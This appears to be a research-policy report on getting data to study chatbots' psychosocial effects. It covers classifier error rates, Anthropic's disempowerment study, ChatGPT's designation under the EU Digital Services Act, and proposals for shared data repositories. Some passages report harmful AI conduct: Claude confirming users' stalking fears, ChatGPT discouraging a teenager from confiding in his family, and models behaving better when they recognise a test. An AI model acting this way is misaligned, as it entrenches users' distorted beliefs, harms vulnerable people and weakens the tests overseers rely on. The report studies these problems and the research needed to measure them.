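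The software also tends to overstate harm, because its instructions favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. It can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This helps a safety team that wants to find every possible problem, but it gives researchers an exaggerated estimate of how common sycophancy is. Anthropic warns against using the descriptions to measure how often harms occur. Its published accuracy check covered only the topics of conversations, and about 3% didn't clearly fit their group. The check didn't test how well Claude judges its own behaviour or users' emotions, which are the judgements that research on psychosocial outcomes needs.

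A classifier that seems accurate can still perform badly when it looks for something rare. For example, if 1% of 250,000 conversations showed signs of emotional dependence, and Claude caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag 2,250 conversations correctly and 12,375 incorrectly.

- There are 2,500 real cases, and Claude flags 2,250 of them.
- There are 247,500 other conversations, and Claude flags 12,375 of them.
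- Altogether Claude flags 14,625 conversations, or 5.85% of the sample.

The researcher would report nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged conversations (2,250 out of 14,625) would be real cases. Because the sample is large, the sampling margin of error would be less than 0.1 percentage points, making the result look very precise. A larger sample would reduce that margin further but would not correct the reported rate.

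If the researcher knew both error rates, she could recover the truth:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 1%. But she would have measured the error rates on WildChat. If the false alarm rate on WildChat were 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. To estimate a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point, she would have to check about 1,800 Claude conversations by hand.

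Errors of this size distort results much less when the thing being measured is common. If half of all conversations contained friction, the same classifier would flag 47.5% of conversations, and about 95% of those would be real cases. Most of Stanford's main results concern common things, so false alarms are unlikely to have inflated them this much. A study of rarer things, such as dependence, delusion or self-harm, would be much more vulnerable to false alarms.

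### When companies ask the questions

Companies could check their labels against users' conversations more easily than outsiders could, but they often choose not to read the conversations for privacy reasons. For OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. No one on the team saw the messages, and they tested their classifiers on public conversations, as the Stanford group did.

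Companies do have other ways to check. In its own study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of each session. More than 90% of the sessions Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Anthropic could run the same kind of check for outside groups without showing them any text, but it couldn't check labels for loneliness this way because no automatic record shows whether someone felt lonely.

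*Who's in Charge?* studies rarer and more serious problems than the Stanford paper. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's software to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality or lead them to let Claude make moral judgments or important personal decisions for them. They describe such conversations as having potential for disempowerment.

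Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. In some of these, Claude told people who believed they were being stalked that this was "CONFIRMED". Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In about 1 conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable. The researchers calculate that, at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

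Sharma and colleagues compared Claude's ratings with human ones, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a "mild" rating from Claude would pass if the human rating was none, mild or moderate. The reported rate of severe cases is only 0.076%, so if Claude wrongly rated 1 conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases. They say the study doesn't provide precise estimates.

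The paper is still good evidence that a company will sometimes publish unflattering findings about its product. It also contains tests that the pilot's partners could not run. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. They then tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to imitate human preferences when it trains Claude, and found that it did not reliably discourage responses with that potential.

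But a company also chooses what to ask. OpenAI's researchers sorted messages into topics using a system the company had developed to understand how people use its product. They found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% concerned games and role play, and concluded that companionship is a fairly small part of ChatGPT use. If someone chats to ChatGPT about films every night because they have nobody else to talk to, their messages would probably not fall into either category. *Bowling with ChatGPT* used a broader definition of companionship and found far more of it.

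People were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 1.9% would be about 340 million. Besides minors, the study excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, as well as deleted conversations. People may be particularly likely to delete the conversations that matter most to research on emotional use.

Most of the regular reports from AI companies are about work. The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers one week in February. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions, and OpenAI publishes figures on ChatGPT adoption on a site called OpenAI Signals. Outsiders can download some of these figures, but they can't ask for categories that the company didn't think of. The pilot's main advantage is that outsiders could ask for such categories.

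### What happened to the user afterwards

None of these studies can show whether a conversation did someone good or harm. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who sent a message Claude had written and came back to say "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These figures include only cases that users revealed in the same conversation. A man who sends Claude's message to his ex-wife and regrets it a week later is counted only if he returns to that conversation and says so. Most of the people with distorted beliefs expressed no regret, because they still held them.

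Following the same people for longer would help, but the pilot's design rules it out. Each study drew its own random sample of conversations, which makes it harder to identify anyone by combining results. It also prevents researchers from finding out whether a user who seemed lonely in April was still lonely in May. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported research that followed users over time.

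Comparing different periods doesn't solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the potential for disempowerment had increased, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They couldn't attribute the increase to any one cause. Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharp rise, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their conversations. As models improved, users may also have made fewer complaints about simple mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

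Repeated questionnaires would help here, as they would with donated histories. OpenAI has already linked survey answers to conversations in its work with MIT. Anthropic could ask Claude users to complete a loneliness questionnaire every month and, with their consent, give outside researchers only the averages for large groups, such as people who often confide in Claude and people who rarely do. Showing that Claude caused any difference would still require an experiment, and *AI and jobs* notes that outsiders can hardly run experiments with company data, because the companies collect and control it.

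## ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act: a legal route to data

Anthropic chose the three groups in its pilot and could have refused any of them. From January 2027, a regulator in the European Union should be able to order OpenAI to give data to researchers the company did not choose. The power comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which EU lawmakers finalised in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. They had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, so it is unclear how much of a chatbot the law covers.

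### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA's heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and giving approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

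OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, updated in November, gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September. Both figures count only people who used ChatGPT's web search, so the total number of ChatGPT users in the EU must be higher.

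### Internal data: Article 40(4)

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two rights. The stronger one, in paragraph 4, covers non-public data and is limited to "vetted researchers". Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the article, sets out seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and need all the data they request. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what the company is doing about them.

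Research on psychosocial outcomes fits that last condition well, because the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to minors and serious harm to mental well-being among the systemic risks. The Weizenbaum Institute points out that researchers don't have to be based in the EU, as long as they study risks there.

Researchers apply to a regulator, not to the company. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the company is established makes the final decision. For ChatGPT, that coordinator should be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI publishes its EU user numbers through an Irish subsidiary. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Coimisiún na Meán encourages EU researchers to take the second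 route because it expects many applications.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives the regulator 80 working days to reject the application or send the company a "reasoned request" stating what data it must provide, by when and in what form. The regulator can take longer if it explains why.

The regulation's examples of data that researchers can ask for include profile information, individual users' engagement histories, records of content moderation and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. These examples come from social media, and none mentions a chatbot's prompts or replies. But the list is not exhaustive, and the regulation allows it to change.

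The regulator also decides how the researchers get the data. The company may send it to them, or they may have to work in a secure processing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away. Whoever runs that environment must log each person's access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company can stop researchers from using standard analytical tools only if the reasoned request allows it.

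In a secure environment, researchers could also check a classifier's labels against a few thousand conversations, which the outside groups in the Insights pilot couldn't do.

A company has 15 days to ask for changes to a request. It can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative that would still serve the research. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. Commercial concerns may justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal.

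If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part and isn't bound by the outcome.

### Public data: Article 40(12)

The second right, in paragraph 12, covers data that anyone can see in the service. Researchers apply to the company without going through a regulator. They can work for a non-profit instead of a university, but they must meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and necessity. The company must provide the data without undue delay, and in real time if technically possible.

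On a social network, this right can cover millions of public posts. ChatGPT has much less public material because people talk to it in private. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes the two features that come closest to public posts. Users can share a conversation through a link that anyone can open, although ChatGPT has no public directory of these links. Paying users can also build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, and list them where other users can search for them.

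Custom GPTs seem more promising than shared links. A researcher could ask for data on every listed GPT that presents itself as a friend, partner or therapist, and study how their makers describe them. This would show which companions people can find inside ChatGPT, but not what anyone said to them. Researchers have already collected conversations from shared links without any special right of access. For most questions about effects on users, paragraph 12 is therefore a poor substitute for paragraph 4.

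### Does the designation cover chat?

Most of the effects that worry researchers arise when people confide in a chatbot, ask it for advice or argue with it, none of which requires a web search. Researchers' access to data on these conversations under Article 40(4) therefore depends on whether a designation based on search also covers conversations that don't use it.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks a company must assess, along with those of its service, under Article 34 of the DSA. They also note that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Even if chat isn't a related system, they think OpenAI would still have to examine how the model is designed, because that affects the information people receive. This would help someone studying how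 ChatGPT chooses its sources, but probably not someone studying loneliness.

Lorente and Gardhouse, writing six months before the designation, go further and argue that ChatGPT works like a search engine even when it answers from what it learned in training, because it meets the same need for information. Whether ChatGPT searches or answers from training is often determined automatically, not chosen by the user. They also argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, because users create custom GPTs and make them available to the public as content.

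The case against is at least as easy to make. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and someone telling ChatGPT about a quarrel with her mother isn't searching websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention a precedent for designating only part of a service, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. Treating ChatGPT as a platform is also difficult. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a service that generates text doesn't meet the DSA's definition of hosting, because it does more than store what users provide.

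The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, explains that under a narrow reading the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency, fall outside the strongest obligations.

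The Commission's public statements don't settle the matter. Its announcement mentions minors and mental well-being, but in a sentence that also applies to Reddit and Roblox and repeats the law's general categories. Its description of ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" is a slightly better clue. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that ChatGPT qualifies because it can respond to prompts, "including by searching the web". The word "including" suggests that the Commission had more than search in mind. In early September the Commission still hadn't published the full decision, and experts told Politico that without it they couldn't say exactly what OpenAI had to do.

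A strict line between search and chat would also be hard to apply, since one conversation can contain both. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of prompts that trigger a search. If each prompt independently had that chance, a conversation of six turns, the average length in the donated histories of *Bowling with ChatGPT*, would include at least one search about 97.5% of the time (1 − 0.54⁶).

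The true share must be lower, because searches cluster in factual conversations. If OpenAI had to release only conversations that included a search, researchers might still receive a great deal of text, but the sample would be skewed. For example, it would include a teenager who asked for a helpline number but not one who only wanted to talk.

### A hypothetical request about teenagers

Imagine that a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether ChatGPT affects the well-being of Europeans aged 13 to 17. The team is hypothetical, but its request could look something like this:

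| What the team asks for | Why it might succeed | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| A year of usage times and message counts for users whom OpenAI's software estimates to be just under or just over 18 | The regulation lists profile information and engagement histories | OpenAI might call its age estimates a trade secret |
| Results of any A/B tests of the teen version of ChatGPT | The regulation names A/B test results | OpenAI may have run no such tests, or measured only how much people used it |
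| Dates and descriptions of changes to the model and its safety filters | The regulation mentions changelogs | Some details could help people get round the filters |
| A sample of conversations, readable only in a secure environment | Researchers can't check automatic labels without the text | The regulator might consider reading teenagers' conversations disproportionate |

The first item would let the team compare users on either side of 18, which OpenAI's teen grants don't make possible.

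But usage records contain no measure of well-being, and Article 40 can't require OpenAI to produce data it doesn't have. The team could recruit teenagers, with their parents' permission, and send them a monthly questionnaire. It could then request those teenagers' usage records, since researchers are expected under the Commission's regulation to combine company data with other sources. The volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but the team could also ask OpenAI what share of all EU teenagers on ChatGPT are heavy users and use that figure to weight its sample. Studies based on donated histories lack this figure. The request should be easy to justify because an aggregate figure exposes nobody's conversations.

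The conversations would be the hardest part to get. Messages about depression or self-harm are health data, which EU privacy law protects more strictly than most other personal data. The team would have to state its legal basis for using them and show that it had assessed the risks to the people involved, probably in a formal data protection impact assessment. It might do better to ask first for labels, such as whether a conversation mentions loneliness, and a few hundred conversations to check the labels against.

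Funding could also be an obstacle. If the team had one of OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers, it would have to disclose the grant, and the regulator might doubt the team's independence.

OpenAI might also argue that the request concerns chat and so falls outside the designation, but that isn't one of the two grounds for requesting changes. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, suggests that a company which thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act. A request like this one could therefore decide how much of ChatGPT the DSA covers. That decision would be valuable to others, though the research team might have to wait for its data.

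Even without a court case, the wait could be nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, extensions or the time OpenAI needs to prepare the data. If the team applied on 4 January 2027 and everyone used all the time the rules allow, the regulator would send its request to OpenAI in late April. An objection and the decision on it would take until late May, and mediation until late August.

### What happened with earlier platforms

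The procedure is new even for social networks. The portal for applications opened on 28 October 2025, more than three years after lawmakers finalised the DSA. One team applied that day for data from TikTok, through the Dutch regulator, and describes the result in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator told the team that its application had failed five of seven criteria. Among other things, the researchers hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests or sufficiently proved that they could keep the data secure and confidential.

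Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, and the applicants' security plans followed standards that had previously satisfied research funders. Their rejection suggests that good academic practice isn't enough by itself, at least until researchers know how much detail the regulator expects. But it came early in a new procedure, so it may be a poor guide to how later applicants will fare.

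Other requests have also moved slowly. On 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened, regulators met the large platforms to help launch the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's guide describes the process as at a very early stage, with the Irish regulator's first reasoned request still to come.

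In the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research group, made a request closer to the subject of chatbots. It asked for data on how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many only read Google's AI-written summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that the group was already using vetted access for this research. In its own announcement, AlgorithmWatch mentions only the application, so it isn't clear how much data, if any, it has received.

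Demand could slow the process further. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 researchers in a 2025 survey by the Irish regulator expected to submit a total of 602 applications within a year. Ireland was then responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services. The regulator treats the survey figures as only a rough indication, and researchers who respond to such a survey are probably more eager to apply than most.

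The right to public data is older, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025, it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) discusses the decision.

Companies can also challenge a designation itself. Amazon did so and lost in November 2025 (Court of Justice of the EU, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). That ruling would help the Commission defend its decision on ChatGPT, but it concerned an online shop, and no court has yet decided whether a chatbot can be a search engine.

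### Data without experiments

Article 40 entitles researchers only to data. They can't require OpenAI to give half of its users a less flattering chatbot, switch off memory for a month or send anyone a questionnaire. If OpenAI had already run such an experiment, researchers could ask for the results. But a company testing a new feature is more likely to record how long people use the chatbot than how lonely they feel, so even a randomised test might not answer a psychologist's question.

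Researchers could partly make up for this by comparing users who got a new feature early with those who got it later, as long as the order had nothing to do with their moods. This would work for outcomes that appear in the records, such as late-night use or messages that mention self-harm. For anything else, researchers would have to start surveying users before the release, which is difficult when only OpenAI knows the date in advance.

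### Chatbots that remain outside

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Researchers therefore can't use Article 40 to get data on Claude, Replika or Character.AI. Some services are far too small to be designated. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates that its chatbot, Duck.ai, had about 0.6 million monthly EU users in the first half of 2026.

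Researchers may have a clearer claim to data on how people use Grok on X than on how they use ChatGPT, because Grok is part of a service that the Commission has already designated. Similarly, AlgorithmWatch could ask about Google's AI summaries because they are part of Google Search. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot had been built into a social network, as Grok is.

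Companion apps are the most awkward omission, because people use them for the kind of relationship that researchers most want to study. An app that never searches the web wouldn't count as a search engine even if it had 100 million European users. Character.AI might qualify as a platform, since its users publish characters for others to talk to, much like custom GPTs. But it would still need 45 million monthly users in the EU to meet the DSA's threshold, however many hours each of them spent there.

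## Proposals for shared research access

Most of the arrangements described so far cover one company or one project. Anthropic chose three groups for its pilot, OpenAI worked with one team at MIT, and EU law applies only to services with enough European users. Several organisations have proposed a more permanent system in which any qualified researcher could apply for data on the same terms, ideally from more than one company.

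### Three ideas from 2024

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, published its proposals in *Grounding AI Policy* in August 2024. In it, Nicholas (2024) argued that lawmakers knew many ways chatbots could do harm but not how often any of them happened. For example, after tests showed that chatbots gave people wrong information about US elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering any questions about elections. Without usage data, nobody outside Google could tell whether this mainly prevented misinformation or mainly made it harder for people to learn how to vote.

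Nicholas wanted companies to build tools for donating conversations, report on how people use chatbots for risky purposes such as medical advice, and experiment with sharing chat logs directly. All three have made some progress:

| Proposal | August 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donation tools | ChatGPT users could download their conversations; users of Gemini, Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Bing chatbot could not | Researchers have collected both ChatGPT and Gemini histories, but donors have typically had to download a file and upload it to another site |
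| Reports on use | Microsoft had published some high-level research on its chatbot | OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures regularly, mostly about work and on questions they choose |
| Direct sharing | No publicly known example | Anthropic has run a pilot, and EU law should open some ChatGPT data from January 2027 |

Some of the safeguards Nicholas asked for are still missing. A good donation tool would show people exactly what they were sharing and let them withdraw at any time. Neutral outsiders would help decide which researchers could use it, and companies would have no veto over publication. Doctors or election officials would tell companies what information they needed from the reports. The August pilot came closest to this, since outside groups wrote the questions and Anthropic limited its right of review.

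### Why donation needs the companies

New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics argued for data donation tools in late 2023, in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*. Researchers can collect data without a company's help by writing a browser extension that copies whatever a consenting user sees on screen. But extensions take time and money to build, and they miss nearly everything people do on their phones.

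They also make the sample worse. The NYU researchers had learned from a decade of social media studies that people would readily share their Twitter username, but fewer would install a plug-in or follow instructions for downloading their YouTube history. Volunteers drop out at each extra step, and those who remain are likely to be less typical of users.

Browser extensions carry legal risk too. In 2021, Facebook shut down an NYU project that used one to collect political advertisements from volunteers' feeds. Facebook cited a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, but the commission said the agreement did not require the shutdown. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect researchers who collect data this way in good faith.

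These are good reasons for companies to add a donation button. The NYU researchers' claim that it would raise no privacy concerns is much weaker. They reasoned that a donated Facebook feed contains other people's posts, whereas a chatbot conversation involves only the user. But *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that donated conversations also contain a good deal about users' family and friends. People are less likely to consider who else is in a conversation when donating it is easy.

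### The Center for Humane Technology's proposal

In 2026 the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that had spent years working on the harms of social media, proposed two larger systems. One is a query system shared by several AI companies, which would let researchers run the same query on every company's data while keeping users' conversations private. The other is an independent repository of donated conversations, similar to WildChat but much larger, with better privacy tools and data of known origin.

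The Center wants shared access to replace partnerships between a company and a research group. Researchers need contacts inside a company even to ask for a partnership. If they get one, they have to trust that the data are complete, and they may hesitate to publish unflattering findings if they hope to work with the company again.

It also gives reasons to doubt that researchers can get round the problem by having one AI play the user and another respond. Nobody knows how closely these simulated users resemble people, and finding out would take a large set of real conversations. Models are also increasingly able to recognise a test and behave better during it.

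From its discussions with researchers, the Center lists what either system should provide:

- transcripts of real conversations, not just summaries
- a way to follow the same anonymous user from one session to the next
- information about product features, such as how memory or access to tools affected a conversation
- links to demographic information, health scores and measures of loneliness
- an agreed standard for anonymity, with software that removes identifying details

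This list goes well beyond what the Anthropic pilot supplied, especially in following users over time and linking their conversations to their health. But it is only a starting point, as the Center is still asking researchers what they need and its proposal does not specify an operator, budget or timetable.

The Center argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on lawsuits for such records. Its example is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. According to the court filings, he first used the chatbot for homework and later confided in it, and it discouraged him from talking to his family. The public knows this only because his family looked for the conversations and then sued.

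The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't a neutral observer, but its point about evidence doesn't depend on the outcome of the case. A lawsuit usually starts after someone has been hurt, and the public sees mainly the passages lawyers quote. One person's records also can't show how many other teenagers had similar conversations, or what happened to them.

### UK Biobank and a cohort of chatbot users

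The Center's model for a consented collection is UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers. They were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010, according to IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed*, and researchers have used their data since 2012. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply to use the data. According to HRA's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*, the biobank vets applicants and grants access under the ethics approval it already holds.

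Much of this would work for chatbots. A project could recruit a large group of users, ask them about loneliness every few months and collect their conversations throughout. Researchers could use the data to answer questions nobody had thought of at the start. Someone who used both ChatGPT and Character.AI could donate both histories, which would let researchers follow people from one service to another, something no single company can do.

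UK Biobank (2026) removes details that could identify someone indirectly, such as a rare occupation or the free text in clinical notes. A chat history is almost all free text, so a chatbot repository would have to release the kind of data that UK Biobank withholds, or release only labels describing the conversations, which researchers couldn't check.

Even UK Biobank's more limited data have been misused. In April 2026, someone offered participants' records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, and UK Biobank then found two more listings there. It traced all three to projects it had approved. In two cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data.

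UK Biobank had moved nearly all researchers onto its own online platform in 2024, but it didn't check the files they took away. It closed the platform after the incident and said in June that it would not reopen it until it had a system for checking those files. Conversations would be harder to check. A table with thousands of participants in it is fairly easy to spot, but a single quoted paragraph might identify someone to a person who knows them. A leak could also do more harm, because a buyer would have to work to find out whose blood pressure was in a table but could simply read a chat history.

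The Center for Humane Technology says that leaving conversations only with AI companies is riskier than sharing them, but it gives little evidence. A repository wouldn't remove the companies' copies, so donors' conversations could leak from either place.

### Existing panels and archives

A small standing repository, the National Internet Observatory, is already running at Northeastern University in Boston. About 10,000 people have shared browsing data with it through a browser extension since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are currently active, according to its *For Researchers*. The data include ChatGPT and Gemini histories. Academics can analyse them in a secure environment if they complete ethics training and their universities sign an agreement. Outside teams have started work, according to the Network Science Institute's *The National Internet Observatory welcomes its first external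 researchers*.

The observatory shows that a university can keep such a panel going for years, but its panel is too small to study rare harms. If one in 1,000 users had a serious crisis, a panel of 2,500 would include two or three cases, while a group as large as UK Biobank's would include about 500. The data the observatory currently advertises also don't include measures of health or loneliness.

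Better software could help panels grow. *Data portability and researcher access* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), describes Pardner, an open-source toolkit for donating data. DTI works on ways for people to move their personal data between services, and it helped organise two workshops on research access in spring 2026.

Another of the Center's models, the European Genome-phenome Archive, would suit data from finished studies. It holds genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and releases them only under strict consent terms. A similar archive could preserve donated conversations that research teams now delete when their projects end. Teams would have to ask donors at the start for permission to share their conversations with later studies, though, because consent to one study doesn't cover every later one.

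None of these collections would easily include children. A repository of adult volunteers would not have contained Adam Raine's conversations, and his parents might not have known to ask him to donate them. Companies do have teenagers' conversations, which is one reason to pursue the query system as well.

### Sentinel and a query system for chatbots

The query system would resemble Sentinel, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines. As the Center for Humane Technology describes it, hospitals and insurers keep their confidential records and send researchers only the answers to their queries. To help a researcher find out whether a new drug causes strokes, for example, each insurer could count strokes among its patients taking the new drug and among those taking an older one, then send back the totals.

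Anthropic's pilot worked much the same way for a single company. A shared system would send the same question to OpenAI, Google and perhaps Character.AI as well, so that researchers could compare the answers. The Center hopes this would also make companies less reluctant to take part, because their competitors would be taking part too.

A medical insurer knows which drug a patient took and can often see from later bills whether the patient had a stroke, but an AI company usually doesn't know what happened to a user after a conversation. To study well-being, it would have to send out questionnaires or link its records to someone else's with users' consent.

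Medical records also use standard codes for drugs and diagnoses, whereas researchers would need a software classifier to detect emotional dependence in conversations. Suppose that 1% of conversations on each of two services show emotional dependence, and that the classifier finds 90% of them on both. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations on one service and 4% on the other, perhaps because people role-play more there, the measured rates will be 2.9% and 4.9%. The second service will look about 70% worse although the true rates are the same. Before comparing companies, researchers would need to check the classifier's results against samples of real conversations from each one.

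The hospitals and insurers that hold Sentinel's data don't make the drugs it monitors, so they have no obvious reason to hide a side effect. An AI company, by contrast, would be answering questions about its own product. An outside auditor could run test queries with known answers, or confirm that the company had included all the conversations it was supposed to. The Center raises the problem of trust but doesn't say who would do the auditing.

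### A shared model for experiments

Neither a repository nor a query system would let researchers change how a chatbot behaves. For experiments, they need a model they can control and software that lets participants talk to it. The software is easier to get than the model. Universities can install Cloze, the platform that Flathers and colleagues built, and run several studies on it at once. Each study can have its own safety settings, above a minimum that none of them can switch off. This saves small teams from hiring engineers to build their own platform, but they still need to find a model.

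Plans for a public model that would serve this purpose are at an early stage. *Public AI Data Flywheel*, a consultation text for a chatbot service built on public models, describes an opt-in setting called "Researcher Access". Users who turned it on would let vetted research partners work with their chats but not their account details. The listed uses are evaluation, topic modelling and related research and development, which would suit computer scientists better than psychologists.

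With users' consent, the operator of a public chatbot could run experiments on the product itself, which outsiders can almost never do elsewhere. But people who choose a public chatbot over ChatGPT may be unusual, as WildChat's users were, and there might not be many of them.

Public computing programmes could also help. Nicholas mentions the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government initiative, as a possible source of support for research on the use and misuse of AI. But computing time would cover only part of the cost of a study like Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, so a programme meant to support research on users would also have to pay for staff and participants.

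Anthropic is funding a $5 million grant programme on users' well-being. Grantees also get technical support and access to its models to build open-source tests of how chatbots respond to people in difficult situations. They work independently and have to publish their results, which is better than the terms of OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers, where publication is optional. But the announcement doesn't mention usage data or trials with people. The Center for Humane Technology's *What is AI doing to humans* points out that a sycophantic reply is only a proxy for harm. A test can show that a chatbot gave a sycophantic reply, but not how the reply affected the user.

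### Would people take part?

A repository would need many volunteers. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 Americans about hypothetical studies in which they would talk to a chatbot. The researchers varied seven features, including the topic, how long the team would keep the data and whether it would ask again before reusing the data. This produced 864 possible designs, and each person judged 12. On average, participants were willing to join 61.4% of the studies they judged.

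Anonymity had by far the largest effect on people's willingness to share their conversations. They were least willing when the study would link conversations to their name and email address, and most willing when they were promised that nobody could trace the conversations back to them. They were less willing if the data would be kept indefinitely rather than for two months, but keeping the data for four years instead of two months made no significant difference. People also wanted to hear about any further use of their data, although telling them worked about as well as asking for their permission.

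The most encouraging result for a repository is that people were more willing to take part if other researchers and commercial partners could also use their data, provided the data were fully anonymous. Wider sharing made people less willing if the data might identify them.

Full anonymity would be the hardest promise to keep in a repository of conversations. The study's description of partial anonymity is more accurate, since researchers can remove identifying information but parts of a conversation may still give someone away. A consent form that said this would therefore attract fewer people than the best designs in the study. The participants had also joined Prolific to take part in research, and they were imagining new conversations about films or medical advice, which is a much smaller request than handing over three years of real ones.

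The study also tested whether people would prefer a public model. Some designs used ChatGPT and others used "ScienGPT", supposedly developed by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The choice of model made no difference overall, but people did prefer the public one for medical conversations that nobody would use for training. A public model might therefore help with some of the most sensitive research.

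In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues found more resistance. Of the 300 American ChatGPT users they surveyed, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The recipients included universities, insurers and technology companies, and the purposes ranged from studying AI's risks to personalising advertisements.

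Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to how appropriate people considered sharing, even when university researchers were compared with insurance companies. This suggests that good intentions alone may not earn researchers people's trust. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details had significant effects, and these were small. With all three protections in place, the estimated appropriateness of sharing was about 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. Removing all three lowered it by about 7.5 points.

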